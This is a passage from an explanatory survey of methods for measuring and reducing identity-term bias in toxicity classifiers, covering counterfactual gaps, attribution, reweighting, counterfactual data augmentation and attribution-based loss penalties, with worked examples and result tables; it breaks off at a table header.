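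Changing a word in a text is a smaller step than changing a person's identity. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) asks what would be different if somebody called Bob were white, and notes that no experiment can answer this. Swapping identity terms avoids the question, but it tests only how the classifier treats words.

Studies calculate the gap in different ways, so their results are not interchangeable. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues define "individual unfairness" as the difference between the original sentence's score and the average score of its swapped versions. If the original sentence scores 0.5 with "Jewish", and the swapped versions score 0.2 with "Christian" and 0.8 with "Muslim", the swapped versions average 0.5 and individual unfairness is zero. Garg, Perot and colleagues' formula gives 0.3 for the same scores.

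Other studies compare logits, the values that a classifier produces before it converts them into scores between 0 and 1. A score change from 0.98 to 0.99 is more than 17 times as large in logits as a change from 0.50 to 0.51.

A gap in scores may have no effect on users. If a classifier flags comments that score above 0.5, swapping one identity term for another can move a comment from 0.10 to 0.40 without changing the decision, while a move from 0.49 to 0.51 gets the comment flagged. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) uses the flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one swapped version gets a different decision. Because one flip is enough, trying more swaps on the same texts can raise the flip rate but can't lower it.

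### When a swap changes the right answer

The counterfactual gap counts every difference in score as an error, which is appropriate only if the two texts deserve the same score. Some pairs don't, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Garg, Perot and colleagues call such swaps asymmetric and give "black power" and "white power" as another example.

Some swaps produce nonsense. In Lohia's example, changing only the name in a sentence about a statue of Christ in a church puts a statue of Vishnu there. Changing one word also leaves other clues to the original identity in place. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, note that people usually write "athletes" when they mean athletes who are not transgender, so replacing "transgender athletes" with "cisgender athletes" gives a sentence that is still about transgender people.

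Garg, Perot and colleagues address asymmetric swaps by concentrating on harmless comments. They reason that these swaps usually involve a comment that is toxic only because of the group it names. Most swaps of that comment will be harmless and should score lower, while most swaps of a harmless comment should stay harmless. Their ordinary classifier had a gap of 0.241 on toxic comments and 0.140 on harmless ones, but some of the larger gap may be justified. Concentrating on harmless comments is an imperfect solution because a swap can also make a harmless comment toxic, as the "black power" example shows. They also limit the measure to texts of at most ten words or symbols, because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense.

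Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, choose the swaps separately for each sentence. In their example, a post tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" leaves the post hateful in the same way, but replacing it with "women" does not. They put each of 77 group terms into the sentence, use GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how probable each version is, and keep only the versions that are at least as probable as the original. A stereotype about one group should become less probable with another group's name, so the method discards those swaps.

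They checked the method on posts from Gab, a social network. In 2.9% of posts with one group term, the original term was the most probable. Three annotators, who were also the paper's authors, saw 500 of these posts with the term removed and picked the original from four options about 75% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When they instead chose which of two swaps better preserved the sentence, their choice matched the model's only 63% of the time, compared with 50% from guessing. A term can also be improbable just because it is rare, so the method may accept more swaps for posts about small groups than about large ones.

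Longer texts need several words changed together. Lohia swaps terms individually and in combination, so that "She is going to church" also becomes "He is going to temple", then removes unrealistic results with a grammar checker and language models. But the method can also replace other words that influenced the classifier with their opposites. For example, "He is a polite white man" becomes "She is a rude black woman", and if the second sentence scores higher, the reason may be "rude" rather than the identity terms.

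Fryer and colleagues had a large language model rewrite real comments that at most 10% of raters had called toxic, with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". Software filtered the rewrites, and three of the authors then checked whether each remaining one was fluent, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same label and kept roughly the same meaning. For comments about Islam, 62% of the rewrites that reached the human check passed, compared with 85% of simple word swaps and 33% of versions with the identity terms deleted. For comments about transgender people, about 36% of the rewrites and 35% of the word swaps passed, though the authors tried only 20 swaps.

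The measured bias also depended on how the comment was changed. Among texts about Islam that passed the checks, Perspective API's score fell by an average of 0.08 when a Christian term replaced the Muslim one, 0.15 when the language model rewrote the comment and 0.17 when the term was deleted. The averages cover somewhat different comments, so the comparison is rough. Fryer and colleagues suggest that the classifier may treat all religions as similarly toxic. Swapping one religion for another would then miss most of the problem, as would comparing error rates only between religions.

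Freer rewriting can change more than one identity at once. One of the language model's rewrites turned a comment about Muslim women and headscarves into one about Jewish men and yarmulkes, so a difference in score between the two comments could come from religion or from gender.

### How much the word contributed

Attribution measures estimate how much each word in a text contributed to its score, so they can be used to examine the complaint that a classifier flagged a post because of one word. The most direct method, occlusion, removes a word and records the change in score. If "Muslim families opened a bakery" scores 0.62 and "families opened a bakery" scores 0.20, the word "Muslim" contributed 0.42. Gradient methods calculate how much the score changes when the numbers that represent a word inside the model change slightly. When a text has several identity terms, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues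 use the one with the largest contribution, whether it raises or lowers the score.

An identity term should ideally contribute close to zero to the score when the mention is neutral. That ideal doesn't apply to all texts, because the word ought to matter in "That's so gay". Attribution can also reveal bias that the counterfactual gap misses. If a classifier adds 0.3 to the score of any sentence that names a religion, swapping one religion for another doesn't change the score, but removing the word lowers it by 0.3. Removing words can also make a text ungrammatical. Fryer and colleagues judged fewer than half of their comments about Islam fluent after deleting the relevant terms, so part of a change in score may come from the broken grammar.

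Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues compared the results of 16 variants of attribution methods with individual unfairness to test whether attribution finds unfair decisions. In one test, the language model Qwen3-4B classified 4,000 comments about race. Average individual unfairness was 5.02 points out of 100 in the half where a gradient method gave identity terms the most influence, and 0.09 in the other half. Methods based on occlusion and those that measure the overall size of a gradient generally worked best.

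Attribution was much less useful for choosing between models. Measuring individual unfairness directly on a validation set was more reliable and often required less computation. A suspected reason is that debiasing changes how attributions behave, which makes them hard to compare across models. A method that lowers the attribution to "Muslim" may therefore not make the classifier fairer. The successful test is also limited because attribution and individual unfairness both measure sensitivity to the same word, so agreement between them is weak evidence about gaps in error rates.

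### Equal error rates and equal scores

Garg, Perot and colleagues explain why having no counterfactual gap doesn't guarantee equal error rates, or vice versa. Their argument relies on different groups appearing in different contexts, as in these four invented comments. The second score in each pair is for the same comment with "Muslim" and "Christian" swapped.

| Comment | Label | Classifier A: original, swapped | Classifier B: original, swapped |
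|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim prayers start at noon. | Harmless | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| The Christian choir sings at noon. | Harmless | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Muslim drivers are idiots. | Toxic | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Christian landlords are idiots. | Toxic | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, classifier A makes no mistakes on the original comments, so both groups have a false positive rate and a false negative rate of zero. Yet swapping the identity term in any comment changes its score by 0.8. The error rates don't reflect this because the test set contains no comments about Christian prayers or Muslim choirs.

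Classifier B's scores depend on the words "prayers" and "idiots", not on the names of the religions, so its counterfactual gap is zero. But its FPR is 100% for comments about Muslims and 0% for comments about Christians. A Muslim user whose posts keep disappearing is still harmed, even though the classifier would flag the same posts if they were about Christian prayers.

If a template test set contains every sentence with every identity term, and the correct label never depends on the term, then a zero counterfactual gap means that every group has the same scores and therefore the same error rates at every threshold. Equal error rates still don't guarantee a zero counterfactual gap. For example, a classifier could flag one harmless template only with "Muslim" and another only with "Christian". Both groups would then have the same false positive rate, even though swapping the terms changes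 the classifier's decisions.

For real comments, the relation between counterfactual fairness and group fairness depends on the causes behind the text, the label and the group, according to *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) similarly concludes that when a classifier's scores don't change under swaps, how well it performs on new kinds of data depends on whether the text causes the label, as when raters judge a finished comment, or the label causes the text, as when somebody sets out to write an insult.

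## Changing the training data

Data-side methods change the training data first and then train the classifier in the usual way.

### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each one appears in toxic comments and in comments overall. "Queer" is in 0.30% of toxic comments and 0.06% of all comments, while "heterosexual" is slightly rarer in toxic comments than overall. In a method called rebalancing, they added harmless texts containing the most skewed terms until the share of toxic comments among those containing each term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because adding only long harmless texts would leave short comments as skewed as before.

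Rebalancing can require adding a lot of text. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted 868 comments containing "gay" in the full Wikipedia dataset, including the test comments. About 498 of them (57.4%) were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. Lowering the toxic share of comments containing "gay" to 9.6% would take roughly 4,300 more non-toxic comments, five times the number of existing comments with the word.

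Harmless comments with identity terms are rare, so Dixon and colleagues took sentences containing these terms from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. Raters judged 99.5% of a sample of 1,000 to be harmless. The researchers added 4,620 of the sentences to the 127,820 training comments. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen article sentences instead.

| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, templates | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
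|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| With random article texts | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| With texts containing identity terms | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

Rebalancing cut the false positive equality difference by 29%, while extra article text alone didn't help in the control. Zhang and colleagues reprint these equality differences at a tenth of their original size, which suggests that the original totals sum the results from ten copies of the model. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 to 11 percentage points, which is still large.

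Articles are written differently from comments, so a classifier could learn that "gay" is harmless in encyclopedic prose and keep flagging it in conversation. The template results suggest that at least some of the improvement carries over, since a template such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything" is conversational.

Klu and Sethi repeated the experiment with Civil Comments, but used software based on their much longer list of identity terms to choose the added texts. The share of toxic texts became more even across groups, and so did the classifier's AUC on template sentences, but its overall AUC was lower than with other methods. They got the highest and most even AUCs by adding copies of comments with the identity terms swapped.

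### Balancing and weighting existing comments

Researchers can also rebalance existing training data, and Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues test two simple ways to do it. Group balancing gives every group the same number of training comments, which prevents large groups from dominating but doesn't remove the association between a group and toxicity. If 25% of 1,000 comments about Muslims are toxic and 10% of 1,000 comments about Christians are, a mention of Muslims still predicts toxicity. Group-class balancing also balances the toxic and harmless comments within each group. Researchers can balance by dialect as well as by the group mentioned. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) gives AAE and white-aligned English the same mix of hateful, abusive and normal training texts.

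Balancing by dropping comments wastes data. Instance weighting keeps every comment but multiplies its penalty in the loss by a weight. Zhang and colleagues use

*w* = *P*(*y*) / *P*(*y* | *z*),

where *y* is the comment's label and *z* is its identity attribute. *P*(*y*) is the share of all comments with that label, and *P*(*y* | *z*) is the share among comments with that attribute. A harmless comment containing "gay", for example, gets a weight of 0.904 / 0.426, or 2.12. The table applies the formula to the Wikipedia counts, rounded to whole comments.

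| Comments | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gay", toxic | 498 | 0.167 | 83 |
| "Gay", harmless | 370 | 2.12 | 785 |
| Others, toxic | 14,832 | 1.03 | 15,246 |
| Others, harmless | 143,986 | 0.997 | 143,572 |

After weighting, 9.6% of the comments in both groups are toxic, so knowing that a comment contains "gay" no longer helps predict its label. This works for any table of counts. The number of comments with attribute *z* and label *y* is *N* × *P*(*z*) × *P*(*y* | *z*), where *N* is the size of the dataset. Multiplying by the weight replaces *P*(*y* | *z*) with *P*(*y*), which gives *N* × *P*(*z*) × *P*(*y*), the number expected if the attribute and the label were independent.

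Many comments contain several of the 50 terms, and some combinations are too rare to count reliably. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate *P*(*y* | *z*) from the terms in a comment and its length. The estimate for each comment comes from a forest trained on other comments, so it can't simply reproduce that comment's label.

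Including comment length in the weights matters for the same reason as in rebalancing. If every toxic comment containing "gay" were short and every harmless one long, weights based on the word alone would balance the totals, but every short comment containing "gay" in the training data would still be toxic.

Zhang and colleagues justify the weights by imagining an ideal world in which toxicity is equally common whichever group a comment mentions. They treat the real dataset as a distorted sample from that world and assume that a comment's chance of being included depends only on its label and identity terms. If that assumption holds, minimising the weighted loss on the real data is equivalent, on average, to minimising the ordinary loss in the ideal world.

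The assumption about how comments enter the sample is doubtful, because the harmless comments missing from Wikipedia's talk pages may be of a particular kind, such as casual mentions of being gay. Weighting makes the 370 existing harmless comments count more than twice as much, but it can't add a kind of sentence that none of them contains. The ideal world is also a choice rather than a description of the internet, where some groups do attract more abuse.

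On the Wikipedia data, weighting did slightly better than Dixon and colleagues' added texts. Weighting reduced the false positive equality difference from the original model's 7.41 to 4.80, while the added texts reduced it to 5.29. The AUC on ordinary comments was 0.956, compared with 0.960 originally.

The difference was much larger on Civil Comments, where *z* came from raters' identity labels and comment length. Weighting reduced the false positive equality difference from 3.09 to 0.09, and adding 15,249 Wikipedia comments reduced it to 0.18. With weighting, the FPR on the template sentences fell from 3.5% to 0.1% and the FNR fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.1%, so the model did not achieve its low equality difference by almost never flagging anything.

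However, the template test favours weighting because every identity term appears equally often in toxic and harmless templates, which is the balance the weights are meant to create. Results on real comments can be less impressive. Surana's reweighted model, for example, over-flagged less but missed more abuse.

### Swapping identity terms

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of training comments with the identity terms swapped and the labels kept. A program makes the swaps using a researcher's list of interchangeable terms. If the training set has a harmless comment about a straight couple, the program adds the same comment about a gay couple, also labeled harmless. It copies toxic comments the same way, so an insult aimed at gay people yields one aimed at straight people.

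CDA evens out toxicity rates between the identity terms it swaps, but those rates can remain higher than the rate in other comments. If 60 of 100 comments containing "gay" are toxic, and 10 of 100 containing "straight" are, then after swapping in both directions each word appears in 200 comments, 70 of them toxic (35%). If only 10% of the other comments are toxic, the classifier can still learn to over-flag both words. CDA therefore targets the counterfactual gap rather than the difference between the subgroup and the background.

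Garg, Perot and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tried CDA with 35 terms. The score for "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.82, while the score for "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.11. The average counterfactual gap fell from 0.140 to 0.127 on harmless forum comments but rose from 0.180 to 0.226 on harmless template sentences. The overall effect may have been modest because the original comments stay in the training set. If each comment gets only one copy, with a term drawn at random from a long list, most comments containing a common term like "gay" are still originals.

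Weighting requires only that toxicity be equally common across groups overall. CDA also requires, as Zhang and colleagues point out, that changing only the identity term in a sentence not change its correct label. An asymmetric swap, such as changing "That's so gay" to "That's so straight", adds a harmless sentence to the training set with a toxic label.

Zhang and colleagues compared weighting and gender swapping on about 12,000 tweets labelled for sexism. Swapping reduced the false positive equality difference from 0.147 to 0.047, and weighting reduced it to 0.057. But swapping did not make the classifier better at recognising sexism. It lowered the AUC on the template sentences from 0.673 to 0.651, while weighting raised it to 0.686. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues found that CDA can shrink the counterfactual gap while widening gaps in error rates.

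Restricting the swaps makes the original label more likely to stay correct. For this reason, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which tests commercial moderation services, uses 34 pairs of neutral terms and mostly short, explicit sentences. The same restrictions would make CDA safer, but they would exclude the indirect and stereotyped comments that are hardest for classifiers. The list of terms also has to suit the place where people will use the classifier. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) leaves out groups such as Sikhs on the grounds that they are irrelevant to hate speech in Dutch society.

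### Generating texts with language models

A language model can rewrite a whole sentence instead of swapping a word, or write new comments from scratch. The Dutch study compares such rewriting with manual swaps and with swaps chosen by how probable the resulting sentence is. *PersonaHate* (2026) generates hate speech from invented personas, because people with persistent hateful attitudes write much of the hate speech online. It tests the resulting classifiers on four other datasets, covering 34 identity groups.

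*PersonaHate* is mainly meant to help classifiers detect more hate speech. To reduce over-flagging, a language model would also have to generate harmless comments about the same groups, because adding only hateful ones would strengthen the association between identity terms and toxicity.

Generated texts can also introduce new imbalances. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports that language models tend to avoid writing some kinds of abuse and that the sentiment of their texts is often skewed. If a model refuses to insult one group but insults another, its texts will underrepresent abuse of the first group. The survey also describes a study in which GPT-4's texts improved a classifier, but each additional batch helped less. The labels still need checking. In Fryer and colleagues' tests, people rejected more than a third of the language model's rewrites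 of comments about Islam.

### Hiding identity terms

Garg, Perot and colleagues replace every listed identity term with the same marker, both in training and when the classifier is in use, a method they call blindness. The classifier never receives a word such as "gay", so swapping one listed term for another doesn't change its score, and the counterfactual gap is exactly zero.

But the marker takes on the average toxicity of the terms it replaces. The classifier scored the marker alone at 0.54. It scored "Some people are gay" at 0.61, and gave the same score when "gay" was replaced with "straight", "Jewish" or "Muslim". That is better for the "gay" sentence and much worse for the "straight" one. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag all four harmless sentences. Blindness also did almost nothing for terms outside the list, where the average gap was 0.090, compared with 0.091 for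 the ordinary model.

A related approach replaces an identity term with a more general word, for example "Muslim" with "believer". The new word keeps some of the sentence's meaning, but bias can move to it, as Garg, Masud and colleagues note in their survey.

A more drastic change is to remove whole comments that mention a group. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, trained one model on Civil Comments with almost no identity mentions and another on an equally large mix of comments with and without them. The two models had nearly the same overall AUC (0.973 and 0.970). On comments about homosexuality, the first model was less prone to over-flagging (BPSN AUC of 0.944, against 0.87 for the mixed model) but more prone to missing abuse (BNSP AUC of 0.927, against 0.973). It was also worse at telling toxic comments about homosexuality from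 harmless ones, which a classifier can only learn to do from examples of both.

### Hiding the words that go with them

Hiding identity terms works less well with models like BERT, which first learn to predict missing words in huge amounts of ordinary text. Researchers then fine-tune these models, or train them further, on a task such as detecting toxicity. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) report in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* that earlier work found removing identity terms from the fine-tuning data reduced bias only in models without this initial training. They suspect that BERT has already learned which words tend to appear near "gay" and that those words can then act as proxies for it.

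Their method, D-BIAS, hides the proxies as well. To find them, it calculates how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance:

nPMI(*x*, *y*) = log[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))] / −log *p*(*x*, *y*).

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of texts that contain the word *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. The nPMI is 1 if the words always appear together, 0 if they are independent and close to −1 if they almost never appear together. If 500 of 100,000 comments contain "gay", 50 contain "homophobia" and 30 contain both, the two words appear together 120 times as often as expected by chance, and their nPMI is 0.59. If 80,000 of the comments contain "the", and 420 of those also contain "gay", the nPMI of "the" and "gay" is 0.01.

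D-BIAS hides every word whose nPMI with any identity term exceeds a cut-off, then fine-tunes BERT on the edited comments. Panda and colleagues compared it with hiding only the identity terms and with hiding 30% of words at random. The table gives the FPR averaged over identity groups, including only groups with at least ten test examples for real comments.

| What the researchers hid in training | Average FPR, templates | Average FPR, real comments | Overall accuracy, real comments |
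|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.31% | 3.55% | 98.43% |
| Identity terms | 7.69% | 3.44% | 98.44% |
| Random words | 7.72% | 4.87% | 98.39% |
| Identity terms and proxies (D-BIAS) | 1.81% | 1.69% | 98.05% |

The ordinary model flagged nearly every harmless template containing "gay" or "homosexual". Hiding the identity terms didn't lower the false positive rate (FPR) for either word, but D-BIAS cut it by more than 60%. The FPR for "homosexual" fell to about 30%. For "gay", the paper gives 38% in one place and 18% in another. The problem was smaller on real comments, where the FPR for "homosexual" fell from 8.2% to 3.5%.

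Some of the proxy words that the method hides are real signs of abuse. The words most closely associated with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments include "homophobia" and "sexuality", but also "sucks", "die" and several slurs. Hiding them breaks the association between "gay" and insults, but the model may learn less about insults. On real comments, average accuracy across the identity groups fell from 90.68% to 89.77% even though false positives fell, so the classifier probably missed more abuse. The method also can't distinguish "gay" used as a description from "gay" used as an insult.

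### Filtering without a word list

Every method so far requires someone to specify which groups matter. Filtering methods instead remove training texts that look too easy, because a model may classify them correctly using shortcuts. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* tests two such methods on 86,000 tweets, each time keeping a third of the training data and the original proportion of toxic tweets.

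AFLite trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data and tests each one on texts it hasn't seen. It discards the texts that most of them classify correctly, then repeats the process until the dataset is small enough. It is likely to remove a toxic tweet that a simple model recognises from one word and keep a harmless tweet containing the same word.

With DataMaps, the researcher trains a model on all the texts and records the probability it gives each text's correct label after every pass. A text with probabilities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 is easy, one with 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 is ambiguous, and one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 is hard. The researcher then trains a new model on only the ambiguous texts or only the hard ones.

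Filtering doesn't distinguish between unfair shortcuts and useful ones. In the original tweets, toxicity had a correlation of 0.67 with swear words but only 0.045 with neutral mentions of minorities, so simple classifiers will mostly pick out tweets with swearing. AFLite left the correlation for neutral minority mentions almost unchanged at 0.043, which was higher than the 0.035 in a random third of the data. DataMaps lowered it to 0.013 when it kept the ambiguous tweets and 0.008 when it kept the hard ones. But a tweet may be hard because a rater mislabelled it, so keeping the hard tweets can also preserve labelling errors.

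### What balanced data can and cannot fix

The methods need different information and work on different parts of the problem.

| Method | Attribute it needs | What it directly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | Listed words or software labels for groups | FPR on harmless texts with those terms |
| Weighting and group-class balancing | Words, raters' labels or estimated dialect | FPR and FNR gaps between groups |
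| CDA | Listed words with suitable replacements | Counterfactual gap |
| Blindness | Listed words, also when the classifier is in use | Counterfactual gap |
| D-BIAS | Listed words, from which it finds proxies | FPR for each identity term |
| AFLite and DataMaps | None | Accuracy on unfamiliar data, not a bias measure |

The main argument for changing the data is that classifiers learn the association between identity terms and toxicity from it. Panda and colleagues cite evidence that biased associations in the fine-tuning data explain most of the variation in a fine-tuned model's bias, while changing the pre-trained model's bias has little effect. Data-side methods are also easy to reuse. Zhang and colleagues applied weighting to two kinds of neural network without changing either, and anyone who later replaces the model can keep the corrected data.

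The main objection to balancing word counts is that the rest of the text can remain unbalanced. Even if "Muslim" no longer predicts toxicity, "mosque" or "headscarf" still might. Klu and Sethi acknowledge that their list of 15,123 terms lacks associated words such as "temple" and phrases such as "kinky hair". A longer list would help, but the number of word combinations grows quickly, and a model that reads whole sentences can use combinations that nobody thought to balance. D-BIAS finds some of these cues automatically, but it looks at only one word at a time.

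Reducing an association in the data doesn't guarantee a matching change in the classifier. In the filtering experiments, the easy tweets had a stronger association between identity mentions and toxicity than the original data, yet the model trained on them flagged fewer harmless identity mentions. All of these methods also rely on the existing labels. Weighting can change how much the raters' mistakes affect training, but correcting those mistakes requires relabelling.

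## Changing the training objective

Most objective-side methods leave the data alone and add a second penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = task loss + *λ* × bias penalty.

The task loss is the ordinary one, usually cross-entropy. The bias penalty is high when the model behaves in a way the researcher wants to discourage, such as relying on the word "gay". The weight *λ* determines how much the penalty adds to the total loss. Suppose that ignoring the word would raise the task loss by 0.02 and lower the bias penalty by 0.10. With a weight of 0.1, the total would rise by 0.01, so the model would learn to keep relying on the word, whereas a weight of 1 would lower the total by 0.08 and the model would learn to ignore it.

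Setting the weight on the bias penalty to zero gives ordinary training. A very large weight can produce a useless classifier, because a model that gives every comment the same score has no bias by most measures. Researchers therefore try several weights. They tend to choose a small one if they select only for accuracy and a large one if they select only by a bias measure.

### Penalising the influence of identity terms

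Attribution measures, which estimate how much each word contributed to a score, can serve as the bias penalty. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, use a measure called integrated gradients. It starts from an uninformative input, moves in small steps towards the real comment and records how strongly the score responds to each word along the way:

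attribution of word *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × average of ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ between *x*′ and *x*.

Here *x*ᵢ stands for the numbers that represent the word inside the model, *x*′ is the uninformative input and *f* is the score. The attributions of all the words add up to the difference between the two inputs' scores. The bias penalty is the sum of

(*a*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)²,

where *a*ᵢ is a word's attribution and *t*ᵢ is a target. The target is zero for identity terms. For every other word it equals the attribution itself, so those words cost nothing.

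Each training step scores a comment, calculates the attributions from 50 intermediate versions of it, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce both losses. Liu and Avci set *λ* to one million, so an attribution of 0.001 adds 1 to the loss. By comparison, the cross-entropy loss for an undecided score of 0.5 is 0.69. A *λ* that large almost prevents the model from using identity terms. They chose it by F1 on validation comments rather than by a bias measure, so this restriction evidently did not hurt ordinary performance.

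Training with the penalty lowered the score for "I am gay" from 0.915 to 0.141 and raised the score for "I am straight" from 0.085 to 0.144. On template sentences, AUC rose from 0.885 to 0.952 and the false positive equality difference fell from 2.77 to 0.01. AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments also rose, from 0.948 to 0.960. The main drawback was that training took 30 minutes instead of one. Applying the penalty to an already trained model for two more passes through the data also removed nearly all of the equality difference, but template AUC was lower, at 0.925.

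Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, penalise a different attribution, called sampling and occlusion (SOC). The influence of a word *w* is

*φ*(*w*) = average of [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *w*)],

where *s* is the model's raw output for "hate" minus its raw output for "not hate". The average runs over versions of the comment in which a language model has replaced the words around *w* with plausible alternatives. The penalty is the sum of *φ*(*w*)² over the listed terms. For "Muslim families opened a bakery", the language model might produce "Muslim students opened a bakery" and "Muslim traders opened a shop". If deleting "Muslim" lowers the raw output by 1.2 in one version and 0.8 in the other, the influence is 1.0, and a weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss.

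A penalty averaged over contexts still allows a model to raise the toxicity score when an identity term appears next to a phrase like "go back", as long as the term adds almost nothing in typical contexts. Liu and Avci's penalty also discourages the model from using such combinations, because integrated gradients attributes part of each combination's effect to the identity term.

Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab. To test it for over-flagging, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the same 25 terms and that they assumed were free of hate speech. The ordinary model flagged 22.2% of the articles. A weight of 0.1 lowered this to 16.8%, and a weight of 1 to 9.9%. On Gab, the larger weight also lowered the share of flagged posts that were really hateful from 69.9% to 64.3%, while the smaller weight left it at about 70%.

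Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments with the original code and reproduced only part of the benefit. For models trained on Gab posts, the penalty again reduced the share of news articles flagged, from 29.5% to 25.4%. For models trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the share rose from 8.1% to 9.1%, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had reported a fall from 7.7% to 4.6%. These shares varied by several points between training runs, so the Stormfront result is better read as no effect than as harm.

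Both penalties also depend on a list of terms. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, applied the SOC penalty to a dataset of misogynistic and other tweets. The penalty raised the average subgroup AUC on template sentences from 71.0% to 78.1%, but when they removed "woman" and "women" from the list, the AUC fell to 68.6%, below the ordinary model's.

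### Comparing attributions as training signals

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues tested whether the choice of attribution matters. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, separately for race, gender and religion, on 8,000 comments each for race and gender and 6,300 for religion. The loss was

task loss + *α* × average attribution to the listed identity terms.

The researchers used attributions based on attention (the weights with which a model combines words), gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and occlusion. They tried integrated gradients only for race and only in BERT, because that method needs much more time and memory. Three other methods are hard to differentiate, so they don't work as a training signal. Gradient methods give several numbers per word, which the researchers reduced to one penalty in two ways, known as L1 and L2.

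For most attributions they tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Occlusion was more sensitive, so its weights ran from 0.002 to 0.01. They kept the model with the highest harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness on the validation set:

2 × accuracy × (100 − unfairness) / (accuracy + 100 − unfairness).

A model with 79% accuracy and an unfairness of 9 scores 84.6, while one with 78% accuracy and an unfairness of 2 scores 86.9, so this rule selects the second model. Wang and colleagues think the rule explains why their results were better than those of Dimanov and colleagues, who had tuned a similar penalty to maximize accuracy. But Wang and colleagues repeated the selection for each bias measure, so the model with the smallest FNR gap may not be the one with the smallest FPR gap, and a platform can only run one of them.

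FNR gaps improved most clearly, shrinking substantially for race, gender and religion. Accuracy gaps also shrank for gender, individual unfairness fell for race, and all the gaps in error rates fell for religion. Most attributions achieved this with little or no loss of accuracy, and the pattern held for both models and on a second dataset. Attention-based penalties and the L2 version of gradient times input balanced accuracy and fairness most reliably.

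The results for integrated gradients show how large the changes can be. With only two racial groups, each gap is the difference between the error rates for comments about Black people and those about white people.

| Measure (race, BERT) | Ordinary training | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR gap, percentage points | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| FPR gap, percentage points | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
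| Individual unfairness, out of 100 | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

The penalty closed most of the gap in false negative rates (FNR) but widened the gap in false positive rates (FPR), even in models selected for a small FPR gap. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to between 77.7% and 78.6%. A smaller FNR gap could mean that the classifier catches more abuse of one group or that it misses more abuse of the other.

Combining the penalty with a data-side method reduced individual unfairness further. For race, it fell from 1.47 with the L1 version of gradient times input alone to 0.001 with CDA added, a level at which swapping "Black" and "white" has practically no effect on the score. Wang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and report only individual unfairness, so it is unclear how much abuse the combined models miss.

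They also found that penalising only pronouns such as "he" and "her" worked almost as well as penalising the full vocabulary of 222 words for each gender. This seems to conflict with the finding that the SOC penalty failed when its list left out "woman" and "women", but a short list may be enough if it covers every group. Wang and colleagues kept a few common words for each gender, while Attanasio and colleagues removed the two main words for women from a list that was mostly about race and religion.

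### Penalising changes when terms are swapped

Counterfactual logit pairing, from Garg, Perot and colleagues, penalises the counterfactual gap directly. The loss is

task loss + *λ* × |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|,

where *g* is the logit, *x* is a training comment and *x*′ is a copy with its identity terms swapped at random. Each step uses one swapped copy per comment.

The ordinary model scores "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and its swapped version, "Some people are straight", at 0.02. These scores correspond to logits of 3.89 and −3.89, a difference of 7.78. The penalty pushes the "gay" logit down and the "straight" logit up equally. The task loss also pushes the "gay" logit down because the original comment is harmless. CDA would instead add the "straight" sentence as a separate example, without comparing the two scores.

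With a weight of 5, both sentences scored 0.14. Blindness had also given them equal scores, but at 0.61. Overall AUC was between 0.962 and 0.964 for all the methods. The table shows what changed as the weight increased. The FPR and FNR gaps are the average differences in those rates between pairs of identity terms.

| Weight | Counterfactual gap, harmless comments | FPR gap, points | FNR gap, points |
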